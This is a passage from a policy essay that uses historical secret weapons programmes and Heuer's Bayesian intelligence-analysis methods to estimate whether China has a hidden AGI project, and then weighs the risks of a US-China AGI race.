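Flyorov's method also revealed nothing about the size or progress of the American project. His letter may not have influenced anyone either. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A spy had already given Moscow better evidence in October 1941, a British report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on that report at first, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

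The economist Armen Alchian made a narrower guess in the 1950s. He worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and wanted to know what fuel the government was using in its new hydrogen bomb. He had a short list of lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. A colleague who knew wouldn't tell him, so Alchian looked up which companies produced each material and phoned a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's had risen sharply, and he correctly concluded that the fuel was lithium. He circulated a memo, but within days the head of RAND made him withdraw it.

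The memo no longer exists, so Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old price lists. He assumed it concerned Castle Bravo, the test of 1 March 1954 in which the United States first exploded a bomb with solid lithium fuel. The company's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test, and to $28.75 by the end of 1954, a gain of 461 per cent in a year. Shares in three producers of the other materials gained 61 to 64 per cent, and the Dow Jones index gained 43 per cent.

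Alchian remembered the price reaching about $13 in the December before the test, but it didn't get there until three weeks after the test. Lithium's possible role wasn't a complete secret, since *Popular Science* had called it "the H Bomb metal" in 1952 and speculated that it might go into the bomb. He was also choosing among four candidates, so a random guess had a one in four chance of being right.

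His question was much easier to answer than whether China has a hidden AI project, because he knew that the bomb existed and lithium had a small producer whose fortunes depended on the metal. Newhard left out Westinghouse, DuPont and Monsanto because one metal could hardly move such large companies' shares. Huawei isn't listed on any stock exchange, and the shares of listed Chinese chip companies move with the public AI boom, which would hide the effect of a secret order.

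### Stalin's bomb

American intelligence analysts knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they were wrong by nearly four years about when it would succeed. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates through the files.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–53 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
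| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Even the worst-case date in the June 1947 estimate was four months too late.

The analysts included veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and first hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Secrecy made that impossible, so they looked instead at the supply of uranium, which a bomb needs. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. Western governments had taken control of most of the known ore elsewhere and had restricted exports of the equipment for processing it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United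 States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The analysts thought the shortage of uranium limited how fast the Soviets could progress.

In the winter of 1946–47 they received evidence that the limit was wrong. A chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3–5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Shipping papers later showed that some of the calcium went to a known uranium works near Moscow.

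The analysts did notice the calcium. In June 1947 they wrote that it seemed to point to two large reactors, but they rejected the idea because they thought Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. Yet they estimated those reserves at 2,200 tons, enough for about three years at 60 tons a month. They trusted the old surveys more than a well-placed witness, perhaps because most of the analysts were scientists used to hard data.

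The Soviets had found large uranium deposits in the mountains of East Germany in 1946, and they used ore that was often only 1–2 per cent uranium. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project by 1951, about half of them mining or prospecting. Spies had also supplied the design of an American bomb, though the CIA still believed in 1950 that espionage had not helped.

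Newspaper readers were unlikely to do better than the CIA. Time relayed reports that Stalin had ordered a bomb within two years, which fits the Soviet scientists' original target of 1947. But the same article mentioned rays that could explode any atomic bomb from 12 miles away.

Estimates of how much computing a secret Chinese project could use rest on the same kind of supply limit. The limit on chips is better founded than the one on ore, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while ore can turn up in many places. It could still be wrong if China has a source of chips that nobody has counted. If analysts learned that a Chinese factory was shipping far more cooling equipment for AI servers than the known chips could need, the Bitterfeld case suggests they would have reason to question the chip estimate before dismissing the shipments.

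### Germ weapons in a medicine factory

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its work on them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Outsiders got one strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military laboratory. American officials suspected a leak, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

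Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme but badly underestimated its size. They learned that it employed tens of thousands of people only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. He had run an institute within Biopreparat, an organisation in the programme that was founded some 15 years earlier. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

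Satellites were of limited use because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. A secret AI project in a commercial data centre would similarly look like ordinary commercial activity.

### Missiles and Iraq

Analysts have also overestimated secret programmes. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American agencies had to estimate how many intercontinental missiles it would build. They knew it could make them, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. In 1958 the agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 by about 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. By September 1961, satellites had photographed much more of it, and the agencies cut their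 estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably even lower.

The figure of 500 missiles described what Soviet industry could do if its leaders made missiles an overriding priority. They had not done so, because their first missile was clumsy and expensive and they preferred to wait for a better one. Anyone who infers a Chinese AGI project from the country's engineers, money and factories may also be mistaking the capacity to do something for a decision to do it. Khrushchev's boasts also show that governments sometimes exaggerate their programmes.

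In October 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Some of the evidence was false, such as an informer's stories about germ laboratories on trucks. Other evidence was ambiguous. The CIA thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but they were the right size for ordinary artillery rockets, and Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

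An earlier underestimate helps to explain the mistake. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than the agencies had believed, and that Iraq had lied about it. By 2002 analysts were determined not to be fooled again, so when they found little evidence, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding it well. Only a search of the whole country could then have changed their minds. Webster's case for a data centre at Beijing Military City has the same weakness.

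### China's unlisted supercomputers

An exascale supercomputer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second, or one exaflop. The TOP500, a public ranking of the fastest supercomputers, depends on operators to run a standard test called Linpack and submit their scores. In March 2021 two Chinese machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, reportedly scored about 1.05 exaflops each on this test (Tom's Hardware, *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier*), but neither appeared in the ranking. An American machine, Frontier, officially became the first exascale supercomputer more than a year later.

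The scores stayed secret for about seven months, until The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported them in late October. At a conference soon afterwards, the supercomputing expert David Kahaner gave a higher figure for Tianhe-3, 1.3 exaflops, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*.

Scientists who used the machines revealed much of the rest because they wanted credit for their work. They submitted results from both to the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly supercomputing award, and a paper based on OceanLight won. Lockwood's *New Sunway* collects details from such papers. Three figures for the number of processors in OceanLight (107,520, 107,250 and 107,136) differ by less than 0.4 per cent. But Lockwood can say only that the machine is "maybe" in Qingdao.

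The papers were less useful for judging speed. The prize-winning calculation reached 1.2 exaflops with 32-bit numbers, but the Linpack test uses 64-bit numbers, which take longer to process. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the test, said he had received no results for either machine, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*.

The operators may have kept quiet to avoid further US restrictions. The US government blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing centres in 2021, and Dongarra suggested in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that ranking first could provoke more restrictions. A Chinese AI company might hide a large cluster for the same reason, particularly if it contained smuggled chips. Concealment alone is therefore weak evidence of a military purpose or an attempt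 to build AGI.

### The chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

The closest precedent for a hidden Chinese AI project is an attempt to copy an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light to print the tiny circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered the technology, and it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, had generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

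The secrecy was elaborate. One former ASML engineer was given an identity card with a false name and recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei coordinated companies and institutes with thousands of engineers but kept its own teams isolated from one another, so few employees knew the extent of the work. Staff on its chip teams often slept at work and could not go home during the week.

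Outsiders could have found plenty of signs that China was working on EUV. A team under ASML's former head of light sources had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 one of the institutes involved advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Older ASML equipment, which the project salvaged for parts, was for sale in online auctions. But these signs didn't show that anyone had built a working machine. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

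He may yet be right about production. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was realistic. A later Reuters report, *China starts production home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, still put EUV production years away.

The story relies on a few anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. If it is accurate, the prototype stayed secret for most of a year and the work behind it perhaps for several years. The project is part of a chip strategy that state media say is run by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, which suggests his commission can oversee large secret projects. A working EUV machine would eventually raise the limit on how many advanced chips China can make, much as the East German mines raised the limit on Soviet uranium.

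### How a hidden AGI project would compare

| Programme | People | Scarcest supply | Signs outsiders could notice | What ended the secret, or probably would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | More than 600,000 by 1951 | Uranium | Calcium shipments | The test |
| Soviet germ weapons | Tens of thousands | None | Anthrax deaths | A defector |
| Chinese supercomputers | Unknown | Advanced processors | Scientific papers | Insiders and papers |
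| Chinese EUV machine | Thousands | Optics and ASML parts | Patents, job advertisements, auctions | Insiders |
| Hidden rival to Colossus 2 | Hundreds of researchers, plus builders | About 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Power lines, heat, a chip shortage | Satellite images or trade records |
| Hidden laboratory with Horinger's capacity | Hundreds | About 81,000 H100-equivalents | Very few, if it used existing data centres | An insider |

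A hidden rival to Colossus 2 would be most like the Soviet bomb, in that foreign governments would probably know something was going on but could misjudge how soon it would succeed. The smaller laboratory would be more like Biopreparat, because it could use ordinary equipment in a place with an innocent purpose. It would also need far fewer people than the EUV project, so there would be fewer who might talk.

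The success of an AI project is also easier to hide than that of a bomb project. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the explosion the following month. Engineers can test an AI model inside the data centre where they trained it. Outsiders might first notice the model when somebody used it, for example in a series of computer break-ins too skilful for any known model. If the state used it only for research, they might notice nothing for years.

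Insiders revealed both the germ weapons and the EUV machine. Open records did little to expose either and were more useful for filling in details afterwards. This is why China's travel limits on AI staff matter a good deal.

### The secrets missing from the list

Outsiders eventually learned about all six of the real secrets described here: the American atomic bomb, the lithium in the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet bomb, the germ weapons, the supercomputers and the EUV machine. This does not show that outsiders always find out, because nobody knows how many programmes are still secret. The discovery rate would be 75 per cent if two comparable programmes have never come to light (six of eight), and 25 per cent if 18 have not (six of 24).

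The list also makes recent secrets look short-lived, because a recent secret can appear on it only if it came out quickly. If China began a programme in 2021 and hid it for 15 years, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat, nobody would hear about it until 2036. The seven months for the supercomputers and the year or so for the EUV prototype are therefore weak evidence of how long China can usually keep a secret.

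Historians know the most about states that lost control of their records. Much of the detail about the Soviet bomb became available only as the Soviet Union collapsed, and inspectors could search Iraq because an army had occupied it. China's archives on its military research remain closed, so outsiders may have made errors about that research as large as the CIA's in 1949 that no one has been able to correct.

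Stories of successful guesses have the same bias. People still tell those of Flyorov and Alchian because both men were right. Others may have noticed a gap in a journal or a jump in a share price and wrongly suspected a secret weapon, but few people would have written that down.

A fairer test would start from the archives rather than from famous cases. Researchers could list every large Soviet military programme and check what outsiders wrote about each while it was still secret. They would also need to count the programmes that outsiders suspected but that never existed, as in Iraq. This would give an actual detection rate, though for a country and period without commercial satellites, online tenders or searchable public company registers.

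## How should the evidence be combined into a probability?

A detection rate from past programmes would help to estimate the chance that China has a hidden AI project, but the estimate also depends on how likely such a project was in the first place and how often harmless activity looks like one. Analysts who skip these numbers and write that a project "probably" exists may mean very different things. Richards Heuer warned in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 per cent chance.

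### Five hypotheses

A claim needs a precise meaning before anyone can give it a probability.

| Hypothesis | What would have to be true at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| State-led bid for first place | Top leaders have decided that China should reach AGI before anyone else, and are moving most of the country's new AI chips into the attempt |
| Deliberate following | Leaders and the main companies could spend far more on the most advanced AI, but choose to let the Americans go first |
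| Constrained frontrunning | Leaders have decided to be first, but a shortage of chips prevents a full attempt |
| Company-led racing with state support | Companies are trying to reach AGI first for their own reasons, and the state helps them without adopting the goal |
| Hidden project | The government directs and conceals an AI project of a stated size and purpose |

The Jamestown Foundation (2025) comes closest to the scenario of a state-led bid. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues against that scenario, but its evidence fits both deliberate following and company-led racing.

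A hidden project could exist alongside any of the other four, so it needs a separate estimate. That estimate also needs to specify the project's size, because the Chinese army almost certainly uses some AI in secret, but a secret rival to Colossus 2 would be very surprising.

The list of explanations may be incomplete, so it is sensible to reserve a few per cent of the probability for ones nobody has thought of. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues admitted that they might have overlooked a transformative development in some provincial laboratory.

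### Heuer's method

Heuer thought most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence fits it. It usually does, but they don't notice that the same evidence fits other explanations just as well. According to the National Academies, American intelligence agencies teach his alternative, analysis of competing hypotheses, in introductory courses.

The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out the procedure. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, including things that should have happened but didn't. For each row, the analyst asks how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, and deletes the row if it fits them all equally well. After going through every row, the analyst reads down the columns and tries to reject hypotheses. Finally, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few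 items, reports the chances of every hypothesis, and writes down which future events would change them.

Heuer compared evidence that fits every hypothesis to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Efficient model designs are evidence of this kind. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had found a way to cut the computing its models need, that Zhipu had adopted it, and that Moonshot had developed another method. Such designs are useful under every hypothesis, so learning about them, or about ten more, should not change anyone's opinion about which hypothesis is true.

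Heuer also suggested filling the table with percentages, as an optional refinement. Each percentage is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The figures below are only illustrative, and they leave out the hidden project.

| Evidence | State-led bid | Deliberate following | Constrained frontrunning | Company-led racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers invent designs that save computing | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
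| Beijing limits imports of Nvidia's H200 | 10% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| At least seven strong developers share the chips | 20% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| A leading developer trains a model on banned chips | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

### From evidence to odds

The rule for changing an opinion in response to evidence is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

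The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a survey that found cooling towers at 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres, but at only 3 per cent of smaller ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of AI data centres have them, whatever the size of the building. The likelihood ratio is then 90/3, or 30, for a small building and only about 2 for a large one. If one small building in 100,000 is an AI data centre, finding a tower at a small building raises the probability that it is an AI data centre about 30-fold, but only to about 1 in 3,300.

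With more than two hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by all the percentages in its column, then scales the results to add up to 100. If the four hypotheses in the table start out equally likely, company-led racing ends at 52 per cent, deliberate following at 26, constrained frontrunning at 19 and the state-led bid at 3. The row about efficient designs does not change these figures.

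The result depends heavily on the last row, which rests on a disputed allegation about Moonshot. Without that row, company-led racing and deliberate following tie at 41 per cent each. Heuer wanted analysts to look for this kind of dependence.

Multiplying also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis. But Beijing might limit imports and keep many developers in business because of a single decision to prepare for a long contest. The two rows would then be partly the same evidence, and multiplying them would count the shared part twice.

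Heuer's original method has no step for prior odds. It ranks hypotheses mainly by how much evidence counts against them, which can give the wrong answer when some were much more likely than others at the start. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had been trained to use it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues about him. By Bayes' theorem, the best answer had a 46 per cent chance of being right.

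Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose that answer, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers could be scored. Only three of the trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. The experiment was small, and the clues were all true, so it didn't test how well the method helps people think of explanations or deal with lies. But it is a good reason to use the table to organise evidence and Bayes' theorem to do the arithmetic.

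### When a search finds nothing

In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer advised anyone about to write that there is "no evidence" of something to ask, "can I realistically expect to see evidence of it?"

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that question. Let *d* be the chance of seeing a sign if the project exists, and *f* the chance of seeing a false sign if it does not. The chance of finding nothing is then 1 − *d* if the project exists and 1 − *f* if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is:

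(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose an analyst gives a large hidden project a prior probability of 10 per cent, with *d* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1. The ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 27, and the probability falls to about 3.6 per cent.

For a small project, *d* might be only 0.15. The ratio is then 0.85/0.9, or about 0.94, and the probability falls only to about 9.5 per cent. The failed search is therefore very weak evidence against the small project, though it is useful evidence against the large one.

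Tests on known sites give some idea of *d*. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In a small sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, but nobody was hiding those sites. They think a state actively concealing its work could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, so *d* should be well below 1 even for a project as large as Huawei's Horinger site.

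#### Choosing the prior

The prior matters as much as the search.

| Prior probability | After finding no sign of a large project | After finding no sign of a small one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| 34% | 14.7% | 32.7% |

The 34 per cent comes from a forecasting workshop described in *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, where six professional forecasters and five policy experts looked at who had developed earlier inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. It is the average chance they gave that a project led by the American government would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. The figure can't simply be applied to China, because they were asked about a different government and about who would succeed, not whether a project exists. Starting from comparable cases, as they did, is still better than starting from a feeling about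 China, but it is harder for secret projects because nobody knows how many past ones are still secret.

The prior for a very large project also depends on the supply of chips, so it should change when estimates of smuggling change. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smuggled chips alone could supply a rival to Colossus 2 at the top of that range, but only about a fifth of one at the bottom.

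#### Searching twice

If a second search were independent of the first and just as good, the analyst could multiply by one third again, which would lower the probability of the large project from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. But two searches are often not independent. Suppose *d* was 0.7 because there was a 70 per cent chance that the state would put up new buildings, which would show up in satellite images, and a 30 per cent chance that it would use existing data centres, where the images can't distinguish a secret project from ordinary customers. If the project exists and the first search missed it, it must be in existing data centres, so a second set of satellite images would miss it too.

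In practice, the second set might show a little more. Suppose it had a 2 per cent chance of revealing a project that the first had missed, and a 1 per cent chance of giving a new false sign. If it showed nothing, the ratio would be 0.98/0.99, and the probability would fall from 3.57 to 3.54 per cent. Reports from ten newspapers whose analysts all studied the same images add almost nothing to a report from one.

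Investigating staff and suppliers would be more useful. If such an investigation had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a project in existing data centres and a 10 per cent chance of a false sign, finding nothing would cut the probability to about 2 per cent.

Random inspections are another way to avoid repeating the same mistake. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical treaty under which inspectors look for a secret training run spread over 130 American sites, each with 16 chips hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. About 235,000 sites could house such a group of chips, so each random inspection has an independent 130/235,000 chance of finding one. After two years of about 2,700 inspections a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 130/235,000)^5,400, or 95 per cent. Outsiders have no right to make such inspections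 in China.

### Deception

Heuer thought analysts shouldn't reject the hypothesis of deception just because they see no sign of it, since good deception leaves few signs. He advised them to imagine being the foreign official who would plan it, and to consider the motive, means, drawbacks and benefits from that position.

Concealment reduces *d* in the formula. If the analyst in the example decides that China would hide a large project well, and lowers *d* from 0.7 to 0.3, finding nothing reduces the probability from 10 to about 8 per cent, not 3.6. Concealment is therefore a legitimate reason to be less reassured by a failed search, but the failed search still lowers the probability as long as *d* is greater than *f*.

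Deception rarely hides everything, and a sign doesn't have to be conclusive to be useful. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing to a secret project before a hypothetical agreement with the United States without "unambiguous evidence" reaching the Americans. The estimate is quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Additional research for Plan A*. The Americans might still get ambiguous evidence. A sign three times as likely with a project as without one would raise the probability of a project from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, which is enough to justify a closer look.

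### Claims that no evidence could weaken

Some people treat both evidence and its absence as support for a secret project. Michael Kuiken of the USCC said he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain", and added, "We should assume that at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). A defence planner might reasonably prepare for the worst this way, but an assumption held at all times is a planning rule rather than an estimate, because no discovery could change it.

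If finding a sign of a project would raise the probability that it exists, finding none must lower it, because the two possible results, weighted by their chances, have to average to the probability before the search. In the example of the large project, a sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1, or 7, and would raise the probability from 10 to about 44 per cent. Finding none would lower it to about 3.6 per cent. The chance of finding a sign is 16 per cent, which is the chance that the project exists and produces one (0.1 × 0.7) plus the chance of a false alarm (0.9 × 0.1). The weighted average is therefore 0.16 × 43.75 + 0.84 × 3.57, or 10 per cent.

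Silence is evidence of a secret project when it is more likely with a project than without one, as it was when papers on fission disappeared from American journals. If silence from Chinese AI researchers would count as evidence for a project, their continued publication must count as evidence against one.

### Assumptions and incentives

Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that foreign leaders see the world as the analyst does. At a 2025 Washington event reported by AEI, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University said that if he were Xi Jinping, listening to what American AI companies were saying, he would find their lead "nearly intolerable". Imagining oneself in Xi's position is useful, but it becomes mirror-imaging if the analyst assumes that Xi reacts the same way. A sceptic who thinks AGI is a fantasy and assumes that Xi agrees makes the same mistake.

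Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, recommends stating such assumptions and checking whether different ones would change the conclusion. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of a state-led bid if Xi shares Silicon Valley's beliefs about AGI, and a 5 per cent chance if he thinks of AI as being like electricity. An analyst who is sure that Xi shares those beliefs starts at 60 per cent, while one who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he does starts at 21.5 per cent (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5).

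People who assess China also have interests. Kuiken said that the American AGI project his Commission had recommended would need an estimated $10–30 billion, which is easier to obtain if Congress believes that China is racing. This doesn't show that he was insincere. But suppose an official who wants a programme would warn of a Chinese race 90 per cent of the time if there was one and 60 per cent of the time if there wasn't. The warning would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise a probability of 10 per cent to only 14 per cent. If the same official said there was no race, the ratio would be 0.1/0.4 and the probability would fall below 3 per cent. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as a warning about Chinese AI from Nvidia or a Chinese diplomat, are much better evidence.

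Agreement between experts is weaker evidence if they learned from each other. According to a *Wired* report cited by Transformer, several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the main work on the American chip controls of 2022. CSET's findings may be right, but an official who came from CSET and repeats them doesn't independently confirm them.

### Signs to watch

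*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that US intelligence agencies track the electricity use of Chinese data centres, chip smuggling, and the most important institutions and researchers. CNAS also wants the US government to track the performance of the most advanced models. Writing down the likely innocent explanation for each sign in advance helps analysts estimate *f* and makes it harder for them to explain away an unwelcome result.

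| Observable sign | Hypothesis it favours | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officials take most new chips from many companies and give them to one or two | State-led bid | Rationing to reduce waste during a shortage |
| A central plan sets a date, a budget and a responsible body for human-level AI | State-led bid | Officials use the term for AGI to mean general-purpose AI |
| Companies can get more chips but use nearly all of them to serve customers | Deliberate following | A temporary surge in demand |
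| Imports rise as soon as controls loosen, and the chips go into training | Constrained frontrunning, or company-led racing if the state didn't order it | Stockpiling before the next ban |
| The state spends heavily on chip factories | Constrained frontrunning | Fear of sanctions |
| Founders put new money into larger training runs without a state order | Company-led racing | Ordinary competition for customers |
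| State institutes get tens of thousands of chips for unproven routes to AGI, such as the work in Wuhan | State-led bid | Industrial policy, or interest in robots and city management |
| A site with no known customer draws a gigawatt day and night | Very large hidden project | A smelter, a chemical works or a commercial data centre |
| Tunnels appear at a guarded site | Hidden project, but only weakly | A command bunker or other underground building |
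| Specialists in one problem all stop publishing within a few months | Hidden project with hundreds of staff | A new start-up, commercial secrecy or a shared worry about misuse |
| Computer break-ins are too skilful for any known model | Hidden project of any size | Talented human hackers, or a company's unreleased model |
| An insider describes a project in details that outsiders can check | Hidden project of the size described | A mistaken or invented story, or an ordinary classified programme |

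## What follows for the idea of a state race to AGI?

Governments have to decide how to respond to Chinese AI before anyone can establish what China is doing, and their decisions may change what China does next. Much of the American debate assumes there is a race to AGI, but people use "race" to mean a contest between companies, a contest between governments, or a threat that only one side believes in. A policy that suits one of these situations may do harm in another.

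### Companies, states and imagined rivals

Companies are racing. Moonshot and DeepSeek compete with each other as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic, and all four would have reason to hurry even if the other country had no AI industry. A 2026 Hoover Institution working paper describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between about five companies and one between the two superpowers.

The superpowers are racing to AGI only if both governments want to reach it first and commit resources to that aim. The evidence that China's government does is weak. Its new Five-Year Plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as Transformer notes, but that commits the government to very little. The American evidence is mixed. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI, but David Sacks, then the White House's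 AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Two governments that want to sell AI to the world are competing, but either could win that competition without reaching AGI first.

The original Manhattan Project shows what can happen when a rival is weaker than people think. Refugee physicists urged the United States to act in 1939 because they feared a German atomic bomb. Germany had a nuclear programme, but by 1942 its army had stopped expecting a bomb in time for the war. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned, but the project continued. By then the Soviet Union had restarted its nuclear research, partly because its spies had reported on the Allied work. The Americans' fear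 of a German bomb had been reasonable, but it helped to start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

### How a mistaken belief can start a real race

Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its rivals become less safe and arm in response. The state then takes their response as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

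AI may meet both conditions. If leaders believe that the first AGI would bring lasting dominance, they will find it hard to accept coming second. They also can't easily tell a rival's commercial data centre from a military one. In an essay collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in an arms-control "dead zone", because inspectors could separate civilian from military uses only by looking into each side's military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AGI, so even a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could lead to a preventive attack.

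A race could start if American officials mistook China's industrial policy for a bid to reach AGI first and funded a national programme in response. Chinese officials might see the United States gathering chips and scientists under government control, conclude that Washington expected a decisive advantage, and start their own programme. China would then be racing for AGI, as American officials had wrongly believed it already was.

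There is a little evidence that American statements already affect the debate in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is only one remark, but Benjamin Todd also heard in China that a US government project might change Beijing's mind.

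Beliefs about the technology matter as much as beliefs about China. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to cut short its usual procedures. James Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives a reason for more patience. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block all of the rival's missiles. A nuclear power that came second would still be too dangerous to invade, so coming second would be bad but survivable.

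### The case for a national AGI programme

The USCC's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI rested partly on a Chinese race to AGI that it had not shown to exist. Better arguments don't depend on China already racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published the same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. He thought that China could compete once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also puts security first, and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

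If China is a fast follower, that is a good reason to secure AI research but a poor reason to start a crash programme. A follower benefits when someone else pays for the breakthroughs, so a government that spent more on research without protecting the results would be subsidising China. A visible national programme could also prompt Chinese leaders to take AGI more seriously. If China has a hidden project, an American programme would neither find nor stop it, but might reach AGI first.

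Supporters can reply that private companies will never protect their models against a determined foreign state, and only a government can provide guards, vetting and counterintelligence on the scale needed. They may be right, but a government could provide these without taking over the research or announcing a race.

### What would a one-year lead be for?

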